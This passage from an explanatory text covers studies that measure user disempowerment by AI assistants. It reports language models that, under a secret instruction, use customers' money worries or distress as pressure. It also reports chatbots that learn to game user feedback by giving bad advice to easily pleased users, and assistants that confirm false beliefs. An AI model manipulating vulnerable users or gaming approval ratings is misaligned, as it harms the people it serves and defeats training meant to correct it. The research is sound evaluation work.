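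About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) were rated as having a severe risk of false beliefs, the most common of the three severe ratings. The average does not show how much risk differed between topics. At least one risk was moderate or severe in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of use. Risks were also more common when users seemed more vulnerable. But the same model rated both risk and vulnerability from the same conversation, so some of that association could come from how it rates distressed messages.

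The ratings were within one level of human ratings in over 95 percent of cases. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every case "mild" would fail only on the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

These rates measure risk rather than an induced shift. If Bob already believes a conspiracy theory and the assistant confirms it, the conversation can count as severe even if it didn't change his mind. Users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users sent messages that the assistant had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it. The count excludes people who felt the same regret but didn't mention it.

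The study also didn't link conversations from the same person, so the figure of 1 in 1,300 could come from many people who each had one bad conversation or from a few who had them daily.

A separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations supports the worry about training on approval. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, often with regret. Users seem to give low ratings when they notice a harm and high ratings in some cases when they don't. Sharma and colleagues couldn't compare these ratings with the ratings the same users would have given a different reply.

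Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will prefer, instead of with raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from barely changed how often it chose a disempowering one. So, on these prompts, training with the preference model would do little to make an assistant disempower people, but it wouldn't correct one that already did.

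### Changing one sentence about the user

A more direct way to measure targeting is to change only what the assistant knows about the user. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, 2026) did this with 15 language models playing customer-service assistants. They first asked each model which of two options it would recommend, such as a refund or a voucher, and then secretly instructed it to promote the other. Each customer's message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, for example "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now."

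Let $e$ be the share of replies that use the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. The measure of targeting is

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

The second bracket is necessary because a salesman can also exploit wealth, by telling customers with plenty of money that they should buy the better seat. If the secret goal raises the rate from 2 to 22 percent for poorer customers and from 2 to 12 percent for richer ones, $\tau$ is 10 percentage points.

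Across nine open-source models, $\tau$ was 10.4 points for money worries (95 percent interval 8.3 to 12.4) and 6.7 for distress (5.2 to 8.2). It was −3.4 for customers who said they knew little about the subject, so they were safer than those who claimed to know a lot. One of the newest models, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the secret goal in at most 2.1 percent of replies, so this behaviour isn't inevitable.

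These models were following an instruction, not behaviour learned from users' feedback. But a developer could look for learned targeting with the same calculation, by comparing the model before and after training on feedback instead of with and without a goal. The test needs no real users and measures a difference between groups that an average would hide. However, it can find only the kinds of targeting that the developer thinks to test for. With Williams and colleagues' chatbots, the developer would have had to think of testing for favourite colours.

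The measure also depends on recognising exploitation equally well in both groups. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that, on the open-source models, missed 15 to 29 percent of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers and 8 to 16 percent of those to other customers. Replies that comfort someone and replies that exploit their distress can use much the same words. Suppose the true rates of exploitation are 40 percent for vulnerable customers and 30 percent for the rest, and the detector misses a quarter of the cases among vulnerable customers and a tenth among the rest. The measured rates would be 30 and 27 percent, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 3. This error hides targeting, whereas the one in Williams and colleagues' scoring would exaggerate it, so developers need to check their judges separately for each group.

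### How far the results apply to feeds

Training a feed on clicks creates the same incentive to treat some users differently. Those users may also be easier to identify from months of viewing history than from a few messages. If 2 percent of users can't stop watching betting videos once they start, a recommender can raise its reward by showing those videos to them and something else to everyone else. Myopic training wouldn't prevent this, just as one-turn conversations didn't prevent it in therapy talk. The same arithmetic about averages and sample sizes applies to feeds.

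The measures of preference shift are harder to apply to these chatbots. In therapy conversations, the gameable users are ready to approve of bad advice from the start, and nothing the chatbot writes changes that, so drift and $D$ are both zero. A comparison with a policy trained on users who can't change would also find no difference, because that policy would learn the same targeting. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than tampering because the chatbot exploits a flaw in how users give feedback instead of changing the users. A feed could also harm people by catering to a weakness they already have, and a platform that measured only preference shifts would miss this harm.

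Feeds and chatbots also differ in what a designer can inspect. A feed draws on videos that already exist, so a platform can label harmful ones in advance, as Chee and colleagues assume. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, and someone has to judge it in context, since "go ahead" may be good advice for one person and dangerous for another. A chatbot also doesn't present a slate, so a choice model can't be used unless the chatbot offers several options. But people tell a chatbot what they believe, what they plan to do and sometimes what they regret, which clicks rarely reveal.

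People usually ask a chatbot for advice, whereas a feed shows them things they didn't ask for. Sharma and colleagues found that users in high-risk conversations often sought the moral verdicts and ready-made messages they received. Choosing a baseline is harder when users ask for the advice. A platform can compare one feed with another or with random videos, but a random reply to "Should I leave him?" wouldn't show what the person would have done without the assistant. They might have asked a friend, tried another chatbot or decided alone.
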